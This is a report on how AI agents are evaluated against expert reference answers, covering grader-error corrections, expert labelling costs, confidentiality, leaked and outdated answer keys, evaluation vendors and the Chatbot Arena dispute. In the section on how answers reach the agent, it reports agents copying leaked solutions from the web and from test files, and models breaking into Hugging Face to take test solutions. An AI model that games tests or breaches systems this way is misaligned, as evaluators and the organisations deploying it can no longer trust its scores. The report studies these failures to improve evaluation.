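The table applies this to a key that is right 90% of the time.

| Agent | True accuracy | Both wrong | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
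| Errors independent of the key's | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| Wrong only where the key is wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Wrong wherever the key is wrong, and nowhere else | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The least accurate of these agents gets the highest score. Wahi's optimiser moved an agent in that direction by deleting the tax rules. The same can happen without an optimiser if neither the doctors who label renewals nor the agent that handles them has the hospital's blood tests.

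Physicians' errors matter for Nolla Health's 95% agreement requirement in Utah. If the physicians were right on 90% of cases, an AI that made no mistakes would agree with them on only 90% and fail, while an AI that copied their mistakes would pass.

### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's mistakes

A model grader makes two kinds of mistake, and they usually have different rates. Its sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. Evaluators can estimate both by having experts label some outputs that the grader has also judged. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

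true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 90% of an agent's renewals. The corrected rate is 0.70 / 0.75, or 93.3%. As a check, out of 1,000 renewals, 933 would be right and 67 wrong. The grader would pass about 887 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones, for a total of 900.

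The correction can raise or lower an agent's score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imperfect grader tends to overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. The grader in this example gives the right average for an agent with 80% accuracy, but it would score an agent with 50% accuracy at 57.5%.

Small errors in the grader's estimated sensitivity matter a lot when an agent is usually right. If the sensitivity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same observed pass rate would imply that the agent made no mistakes. An evaluator should therefore report a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the grader passes 30% of outputs, and experts need to label about 200 cases to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, however many outputs the grader scores.

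### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the grader's average error directly. Experts label a random sample of the outputs, and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the grader's on the same sample. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the estimate is

grader's average on the other outputs − average of (grader's verdict − expert's verdict) on the sample.

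Suppose the grader passes 90% of 10,000 renewals. Doctors then label a separate random sample of 200. They approve 187 of these, while the grader passes 180. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 3.5 percentage points too low, so adding 3.5 points to the original 90% gives an estimated pass rate of 93.5% for the agent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

The grader can be badly biased as long as the labeled sample shows how. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the invented example of a student testing whether a plain-writing feature improves a program's output. The grader gives longer texts higher scores and the feature shortens texts, so the raw scores show no benefit. The student then labels 15 random outputs from each version of the program without knowing which version produced them. Correcting the scores with these labels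 shows that the feature helps.

The sample has to be random. If doctors label only the renewals the grader rejected, they will see none of the wrong renewals it passed, and the correction will make the agent look better than it is.

A better grader makes the estimate more precise, but a mediocre one adds little precision. The margins below come from the variance formulas of Chen, Lu and colleagues. They assume a true accuracy of 93.3%, the grader from the example above, 200 random expert labels and an unlimited number of graded outputs.

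| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 3.3 points too low, however many outputs it grades |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±4.3 points |
| The 200 expert labels alone | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, grader weighted by its usefulness | ±2.7 points |

In this example, the first correction is less precise than ignoring the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance of the two methods when there are many cases. The weighted version does best because it reduces the grader's influence when its verdicts are poor predictors of the experts'. It is about as precise as using 327 expert labels alone, so however many renewals this model grades, it adds about as much precision as 127 more labels from doctors. That may still be worthwhile if doctors' time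 is scarce.

### Reusing a grader's measured error rates

Expert labels are expensive, so an evaluator will want to measure a grader's accuracy once and use the result for every new version of the agent. Researchers disagree about how safe this is. Lee and colleagues show that correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity still works when the share of correct outputs changes, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. Their result depends on the grader's error rates staying the same on the new outputs.

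Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on two small models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured a grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the result of a biology comparison was wrong about which model was more accurate, with high confidence.

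Farrow and colleagues' graders noticed bad advice about urgency far more often than wrong doses, which suggests that a grader's specificity changes with the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Suppose a developer releases a new version of the renewal agent that is still right 93.3% of the time but now makes mostly dosage errors, and the grader's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The grader will pass 92.7% of the renewals. An evaluator who corrects this with the old specificity will report an accuracy of 96.9%, although the true figure is still 93.3%. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader separately on each model before deciding whether they can share a correction, but then using the grader saves less expert work.

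A fresh random sample for each version avoids this problem. But both corrections estimate the verdicts the experts would have given on every output, so they keep any mistakes the experts made because records were missing, as in the metformin case.

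## Cost, confidentiality, leaks and ageing of reference answers

Evaluators who want fresh labels for every new version of an agent have to pay experts each time. A reusable answer key spreads the cost over many tests, but only until its answers leak or go out of date. The most realistic cases may not be available at any price, because they contain patients' records, lawyers' advice or a company's secrets.

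### What a thousand expert answers cost

Several companies now recruit experts for AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Mercor, advertised an average rate of $86 an hour and payments of about $2 million a day, enough for roughly 23,000 hours of work a day at that rate. Hornstein and Weinberg put a rival's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Independent evaluators have to compete with developers for the same doctors and lawyers.

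Pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled from job advertisements in November and early December 2026, lists median hourly rates of $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, $20 to $141 for law, and $18 to $180 for finance and accounting, depending on the platform. The platforms recruit in different countries and for different jobs, so the lowest rate may not buy the same expertise as the highest.

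The time per case varies even more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal documents. The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document with a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose the better of two. Each comparison of professional work in *GDPval* (2025) took over an hour on average. Writing a case takes longer still. The 39 legal experts who built *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, averaged three hours per case.

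As a rough budget, suppose an evaluator wants reference answers for 1,000 cases and two experts each spend an hour on every case, which takes 2,000 hours. If they disagree on 29% of cases, as the graders in *GDPval* did, a third expert needs another 290 hours to settle the disputes, at an hour each. The total is then 2,290 hours, or 5,290 if experts also write the cases, at three hours per case.

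| Hourly pay | Basis | Review and adjudication | With case writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37 | Lowest platform median for medicine, AITraining.jobs | $85,000 | $196,000 |
| $86 | Mercor's advertised average | $197,000 | $455,000 |
| $125 | Value of a recruited lawyer's time, Yang and colleagues | $286,000 | $661,000 |
| $180 | Highest platform median for medicine, AITraining.jobs | $412,000 | $952,000 |
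| $1,000 | Value of a large law firm's time, Yang and colleagues | $2.3 million | $5.3 million |

These sums leave out the recruiter's margin, training and the cases that reviewers throw away. Yang and colleagues avoided part of the cost because the law-firm lawyers worked pro bono.

Quick judgments are much cheaper. At 1.9 minutes each, the reviews and adjudication in this budget would cost about $9,000 at $125 an hour. But the lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts. In a follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues reversed which document was longer and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for the better documents was associated with length. They caution that a good legal document may need to be longer.

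Money doesn't solve the shortage of people with the right speciality. In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), 11 physicians reviewed agent tasks from 21 medical specialities, so some must have covered more than one field or worked outside their own. Two specialists in each field would have meant recruiting 42 physicians. Contracts can shrink the pool further, because a developer may forbid its experts to work for competitors. An expert who has seen one company's secret cases also can't forget them when she writes cases for another. The contracts are seldom public, so it is hard to know how common such restrictions are.

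### Cases that outsiders may not see

A hospital can't simply hand its patients' records to an evaluator. A law firm that shares a client's file may lose the legal privilege that protects the file from disclosure in court, and a bank may treat its lending rules as trade secrets. Evaluators therefore remove identifying details from real cases, invent cases, or test the agent inside the organisation that holds the records.

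Liu and colleagues used real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The patient records came from a Stanford research database that already left out patients' identities. The researchers also shifted dates, changed demographic details and adjusted clinical values, and physicians checked the results.

That check is necessary because a small adjustment can change the correct answer. If doctors stop metformin when a measure of kidney filtration falls below 30, changing a result from 31 to 29 makes a correct renewal wrong. De-identification also makes it hard to connect a file to records held elsewhere. Once the clinics remove the metformin patient's name, an evaluator can't match her file with the blood test from the hospital in another town, or find out later how she did.

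Using invented patients avoids privacy problems, and whoever writes the case knows the intended answer. But Liu and colleagues note that synthetic records typically lack the combinations of diseases, irregular data and long histories found in real patients' records. An invented case can also include only the problems its writer thought of.

Public documents are another substitute for confidential material, especially in law. The tasks in *JudgmentBench* are hypothetical and use public documents, and *PLawBench* draws partly on published Chinese court judgments. Judgments only cover disputes that reached a court, so they leave out the advice that helped other clients avoid litigation.

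On-site evaluation uses the real records, including their gaps. A hospital can run the agent on its own files, have its doctors judge the results, and publish only the totals. Outsiders then can't check the doctors' judgments, rerun the test, or tell whether a hospital with different patients and record-keeping habits would get the same result. If the agent's model runs on the developer's servers, the records still leave the hospital.

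### What developers and evaluators hide from each other

An evaluator with secret cases still has to send them to the developer's system. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers and receive questions through an interface called an API, so the developer could record every question.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that each side needs privacy from the other. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it may require from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. They call the situation a mutual privacy problem when

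P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

meaning that each party may require something the other wants to hide.

The developer wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its design, but the evaluator may need to inspect the training data to check whether it contains the test questions. The evaluator wants to protect those questions and the scoring method, while the developer wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to agreed limits and handling confidential information safely. The developer can get that assurance by watching the evaluator's activity, but it would then see the questions.

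Knowing how a test is run can be enough to spoil it. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure. When the software detected ordinary driving, it weakened the emission controls.

Some developers promise certain customers that they won't retain their data. Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators can get this promise or could verify that it is kept. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept another set fully hidden.

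Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control.

Cryptography could replace some of that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. But existing work protects the developer, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method that would prove to an evaluator that the developer isn't recording questions.

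Hardware may offer more protection. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner, so it could hold the model and the test together. In an early demonstration, however, the enclave could run only benchmarks, and the developer had to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes software from OpenMined that supports enclaves and related techniques. In the software's core workflow, a researcher proposes questions, the developer approves them, and the researcher receives the answers without learning anything else about the system. This suits an evaluator who wants to study a developer's confidential data, but it doesn't protect a secret test, because the developer has to see the questions to approve them.

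Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objections that the public can't judge the quality of a private evaluation and that a developer who knows the method can help improve it. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors identify concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and developers could help by giving them more access and information. Some findings might then take longer, but the evaluator would stay more independent.

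A test on real medical records also involves the hospital, and the developer and evaluator may both lack the right to see its patients' files. An enclave would then have to protect the secrets of all three.

### How answers reach the agent

Published answers can enter a model's training data, because developers train on much of the public web. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

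An agent with web access can also find the answer during the test, even if the answer was not in its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) identified this problem. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then measured it on six medical benchmarks, mainly with Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent. A language model checked whether the pages the agent retrieved revealed the reference answer.

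| Benchmark | Questions | Answer revealed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical questions | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since the checker missed about one leak in six on Medbullets, where people also labelled the pages. In one case, the agent found the answer on the study-help site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and copied it. In the largest group of leaked MedMCQA questions, the agent was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% on the whole benchmark. But most benchmarks had few leaks, and the agent would have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

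The risk depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, it visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. The Tongyi agent had found answers to only 2.7% of that benchmark's questions.

Answers to coding and security tests leak too. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described a search through its own evaluation records. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the web three times and o3 had done so once. On 498 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a later version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI considers successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

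Agents without web access can still find answers left in the test files. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a configuration file. At the AI company Poolside, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, explain that the task files still contained the history of changes to the code. Answers stored elsewhere may not be safe either. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that models in an internal security test had broken into the data-hosting company Hugging Face and taken test solutions from its database.

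Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, full records of what agents search for and read, and private or newly generated questions. Isolating a research agent also prevents the web searches that the tester wants to evaluate. Testers can use the search records to discard questions whose answers leaked, but the remaining questions may be harder or easier than the original set.

### Why secrecy can protect errors

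Secret questions are harder to train on or look up. Truong and colleagues propose the SAT, the American college admission test, as a model for AI benchmarks. The SAT's owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes what the test is meant to measure and how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues want even stricter secrecy for AI benchmarks, because testers send the questions to the developer's servers every time they test a commercial model.

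When a test's design is published but its answer key is private, outsiders can judge whether the test measures something useful but can't check the key for wrong answers. *JudgmentBench* shows what they may miss, using tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Harvey then let Yang and colleagues publish 30 of the tasks.

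Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality and asked the lawyers to judge them. When the lawyers used the rubrics, the better answer received the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Lawyers who chose between two answers without scoring them preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. The comparison may understate how well the rubrics work, because the researchers created the quality levels by instructing the model, and the rubrics may measure different qualities. But outsiders could not have discovered the problem or disputed the result while the tasks were secret.

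A test builder could publish the answers to a random set of cases after each round of testing and replace those cases with new ones. If nine of 100 answers were wrong, a random 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the error. Replacing 30 cases would cost about $20,000 under the budget above, at $125 an hour. The builder could instead show the whole key to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. This reveals less to the public, but everyone else has to trust those experts.

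### Answers that go out of date

A reference answer can be right when an expert writes it and wrong a year later. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023. Its key lists China as the most populous country, so in 2025 a model that correctly answered "India" lost a point. SelfAware took questions from older datasets, so its answers may be older than the benchmark itself.

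Jiang and colleagues compared the reference answers in five general-knowledge benchmarks with answers they retrieved from the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched the retrieved ones. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. Some mismatches are probably retrieval errors, since human reviewers accepted only 89.5% of a sample of the retrieved answers. Age alone doesn't explain the differences between benchmarks. The oldest, from 2017, had a mismatch rate of 37%, while the highest rate came from one released in 2019.

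Medical answers change as well. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration revised its advice on metformin to allow more patients with reduced kidney function to take it. An agent graded against a 2015 answer key could therefore be penalised for renewing a prescription that the newer advice permits. Tasks that depend on prices or live websites can go out of date within days, as the broken AssistantBench tasks show.

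Test builders can record when each answer was correct and which law, guideline or price list it relied on. In *PhysicianBench*, every task states the current date and comes with a fixed copy of the patient's record, so a later blood test can't change the answer. Shifting dates to protect privacy can make an answer wrong for its stated date. If a test builder moves a metformin case from 2015 to 2017, the doctor's original decision may conflict with the advice in force in 2017.

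A legal question that specifies a date can stay useful after the law changes. If a court would apply the rules in force when the parties signed a contract in 2024, the 2024 answer remains correct for that contract. The test builder needs to keep the old case and add one for contracts signed under the new law.

A versioned answer key preserves each edition and records what changed and why. This matters most when the key changes often, as it does in Huang and colleagues' audit-then-score procedure, but it also matters when a test builder repairs the scoring. An updated version of CVE-Bench, in which agents attack software with known flaws, closed loopholes that let models pass without using the intended flaw. A lower score on the new version could mean that an agent has got worse or that it can no longer use the loopholes. The evaluator has to run the old and new agents on the same version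 to find out which.

An expiry rule removes an answer from scoring until an expert confirms it again. An event can trigger expiry, such as a new drug label or a court ruling, but someone has to watch for such events and know which cases they affect. A fixed date, such as a year after the last review, works even when nobody has noticed a change, but experts spend time rechecking answers that are still correct. Reviewing 1,000 cases a year for an hour each would cost $125,000 at $125 an hour. A test builder could save money by setting earlier expiry dates for answers about drugs and prices than for answers about anatomy.

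Leaks can hide that an answer key is out of date. If an exam-preparation site still shows the old advice on metformin, an agent that copies it will match an old key, while an agent that follows the current advice will fail. Wang and colleagues found stronger signs of leakage in older benchmarks, which websites have had more time to copy.

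## What evaluation vendors sell and what they cannot supply

A hospital or bank that can't afford to write 1,000 reference answers and keep them current can buy part of the work from an evaluation vendor. Vendors sell expert judgments, benchmarks, leaderboards, custom tests, and software that scores agents. Before trusting a score from any of these, a buyer needs to know who decided the right answers.

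### Where each product gets its answers

Scoring software stores the transcript of each run and applies checks to it. Promptfoo, for example, lets developers test an AI application before release, including with attacks meant to make it misbehave. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it. Arize also monitors agents after release. Its Arize AX product measures how often an AI makes things up and whether the AI's responses and actions are correct, according to CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*.

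Either the customer defines "correct" by entering reference answers and rules, or a model grader determines what is correct. A dashboard score of 94% can mean that 94% of outputs matched the customer's answers and rules, or that a language model graded 94% of them as correct.

Some software also builds test sets. Liora reports that Quotient AI's product analyses complete records of agents' work and groups the failures it detects into test cases. The product would miss unnoticed errors such as the metformin renewal.

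Other vendors recruit experts. Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade model outputs, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. A kidney specialist hired this way knows when metformin is dangerous, but doesn't know whether a particular clinic wants doubtful requests refused or passed to a doctor. Private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, often rely on the same kind of experts.

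The best-known leaderboard, Arena, uses public votes instead. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena, and later became a company called LMArena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. It converts them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s. On the usual scale, and leaving out ties, the chance that model i beats model j is

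P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their comparisons. Nobody writes a reference answer, so the score measures what voters prefer, and voters may not know which answer is right.

Surge AI examined 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells expert labels, so it gains if buyers distrust public votes. Many of the votes also concern style or taste rather than fact. But one of its examples is easy to check. The winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, but the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

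Custom testers attack or examine one client's system. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that one of them, Haize Labs, now belongs to Beacon, which plans to use it for 45 software companies. Testers can recognize some failures without an answer key, such as an agent handing over another customer's data. But if a sales agent grants a 20% discount, the tester has to ask the client whether that was allowed.

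| Product | Usual source of the reference answer | What the buyer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring software | The customer's key and rules, or a model grader | The key, or expert labels to check the grader |
| Expert labels | Experts the vendor hires | Its own policies and records |
| Private benchmark | Experts the vendor hires | Evidence that the cases resemble its own |
| Leaderboard based on votes | Members of the public | Evidence that voters can recognise correct work in its field |
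| Custom test | The vendor's testers and the customer | Rules on what the agent may do |

### What only the customer can decide

Evaluation software can apply a definition of correctness to a million runs, but much of that definition has to come from the organisation that uses the agent. For example, only a clinic can say how recent a kidney test must be for the agent to renew metformin without a doctor, and which of the clinic's records to trust.

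The clinic also has to decide which errors matter most, though a vendor can count them. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 renewals. The first wrongly renews 5 prescriptions and wrongly refuses 60, while the second wrongly renews 15 and wrongly refuses 20. The second is more accurate, at 96.5% compared with 93.5%. But the first is the better choice if a wrong renewal does more than four times as much harm as a wrong refusal, because it makes 10 fewer wrong renewals and 40 more wrong refusals.

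Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) describes a way to get this kind of knowledge from a customer. A Microsoft team was building an assistant that answers questions from a company's own data. The team held a workshop where the company's experts wrote down questions from their daily work, including ones that require searching several systems. Microsoft preferred these to invented questions, which often don't reflect users' concerns or wording.

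The team and the company's data scientists then wrote a database query for each question. They ran the queries on typical cases, cases that should return no records, and unusually large or messy cases. A program put each question, query and result into a spreadsheet, and the company's experts marked the rows where the team had misunderstood the question or used the wrong data. The team corrected its queries and sent out a new spreadsheet.

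This division of labour is sensible, because a query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. The people who asked the question are likely to notice. Microsoft doesn't report how many errors the experts found or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how well the method works. The method also depends on the customer's records being complete. A query for the metformin patient's latest kidney result would return nothing, and Microsoft's program would automatically tag the row as a "negative case". The expert would have to realise that an empty result doesn't mean healthy kidneys.

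### A customer's faulty key

Customers can also supply a faulty answer key. Rapidflare's *Proving It* describes two customers who wanted proof that the company's question-answering agent was accurate. Rapidflare sells that agent, so it benefits when the agent's apparent mistake turns out to be the customer's.

One Rapidflare customer brought more than 800 questions with expected answers, and the agent scored about 70%. When Rapidflare examined the failures, it found that most of the expected answers contradicted the customer's own published documentation. The customer had generated the expected answers with a language model, which had repeated one invented statement across several questions, used product names that did not exist, and cited sections about unrelated products. After the expected answers were corrected, the agent scored about 95%, though its own answers had barely changed.

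The evidence for many of these corrections is probably good, since the customer could check the cited page. Rapidflare also reports mistakes of its own, including an invented specification. But it describes looking for errors only among the failures, and corrections found that way will mostly raise the score. The agent initially passed about 560 of 800 questions, and the corrections added about 200, bringing the score to about 95%. If the agent's answer and the answer key were wrong in the same way on 28 of the original 560, the true rate would be about 91.5%. Someone would have to check a random sample of the passes to estimate how many such errors there are.

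The other customer had more than 600 questions and no answers. Rapidflare built the answer key from the customer's documents, listing for each question the facts an answer must contain, facts that would be useful, and plausible false claims that should make it fail. It traced every item to a published source and refused to let a language model write the answers from memory. Still, Rapidflare both sold the agent and wrote its test. The work also exposed gaps that no vendor could fill. Some specifications existed only in an employee's inbox, and some discontinued products no longer appeared in any document the agent could reach.

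### Vendors whose customers or owners build AI

Many expert-data firms earn money from the developers whose models they might also test. A firm's experts may write examples that teach a model what a good legal memo looks like, and the firm may later ask its experts to grade that model's memos. Even if the firm keeps the test questions out of the training data, the model may score well because it has learned those experts' habits. The firm also has a reason not to embarrass a large customer.

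A product sold for training AI agents can often double as a test. In July 2026, Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor had bought Deeptune, which makes simulated workplaces for agents. Such an environment has to score each attempt for the model to learn from it, so a developer could use it for either training or testing. Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. In 2025, Meta took a stake in Scale AI, which sells training data and runs leaderboards. These arrangements give vendors an incentive to score leniently, but they aren't evidence that any vendor changed a score.

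Developers and software platforms have also been buying companies that make scoring software. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for creating and running agents. Webster and D'Angelo said Promptfoo would remain open source. Teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo, so some of them may now use an OpenAI tool to compare OpenAI's models with rival models.

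This conflict is milder if the customer writes the answer key, because anyone can inspect the code and run it on their own cases. The owner can still influence which tests the software suggests, which failures its reports emphasise, and how well it supports competing models. The conflict is more serious if the customer also lets the owner's model do the grading.

In August 2026, Dynatrace announced that it intended to acquire Arize (Arize, 2026). CRN gives the price as $915 million. Dynatrace sells software that monitors companies' computer systems, so the purchase wouldn't give a leading model developer control of the test. Databricks, which sells tools for building agents, has bought Quotient AI, according to Liora. A new owner may change the priorities of a product that customers rely on.

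### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Arena earns money from companies it ranks. In September 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, launched a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results from its users' feedback. By June 2026, it was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. Its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations.

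Arena promises to rank every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. Sacra argues that Arena has a strong reason to keep this promise, because developers would get little value from a ranking they could buy. That should deter Arena from selling places on the leaderboard, but rules that are the same for everyone can still favour companies with more models to submit. The main dispute about Arena was partly about such rules, and it began before Arena had a paid service.

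*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Every score contains some random error. If a developer tests N versions and keeps the one with the best measured score ŝ, then

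E[max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N)] > E[ŝₖ] for every version k,

and the winning score will on average be too high even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models fell between those.

They also estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Developers can train on the conversations they receive. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

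Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than commercial rivals.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that LMArena's testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit several versions, and that large developers submit more because they build more. It attributes the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. It also objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation where private testing raised scores by about 100 points. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. The response adds that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a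 model grader, so a gain there may not carry over to human votes.

LMArena is right about the overlapping intervals, but a developer can exploit noise of that size by keeping the best of many scores. If 27 identical copies of a model each had about the uncertainty reported for those two, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high on average. That is more than LMArena's estimate, which assumes more precise scores, but much less than 100 points. A 20-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 53% of comparisons, which is a small difference in quality but can move a model past several competitors.

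As LMArena argued, fresh votes remove this error, but the developer has still chosen the version that voters liked best out of 27. LMArena considers that choice legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But if voters sometimes reward confident mistakes, a developer who selects for votes may select for those mistakes too. The programmer Simon Willison also objected to LMArena's first response, arguing that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information about how well a developer's models usually do.

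Arena has since adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out its current rules.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena shares private results only with the developer, who may withdraw a version during testing |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
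| Retire commercial and open models at equal rates | No such rule; Arena may retire a model that is outdated, unavailable or clearly worse than cheaper ones |
| Show models where more votes would reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments for accuracy and user experience |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

If a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule is stricter than the one Arena planned in 2025, which would have applied only when a developer tested more than ten versions at once.

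Arena's commitment to releasing data has weakened. LMArena (2025) promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promises only "a fraction of the data collected". That fraction could still include every leaderboard vote, but Arena does not commit to that there.

Arena now scores agents as well, which requires more decisions about what counts as good work. In October 2026, it changed its measure of how reliably agents use the command line to give models credit for sessions without failed commands. Many models changed position, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The same month, it raised $200 million and introduced an alignment leaderboard, which tests whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source, or falsely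 claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes Arena's argument that the world needs a neutral third party for such tests. A buyer would need to know how Arena determines that a task is unfinished.

### Buying an evaluation or doing it in-house

A vendor that tests hundreds of agents will have seen failures that a clinic testing its first one would not think of. It can also give several competing products the same cases under the same conditions, whereas each developer's own results come from a test the developer chose. Customers can also share the cost. If 20 clinics split the previous section's $286,000 budget for reviewing 1,000 cases, each would pay $14,300.

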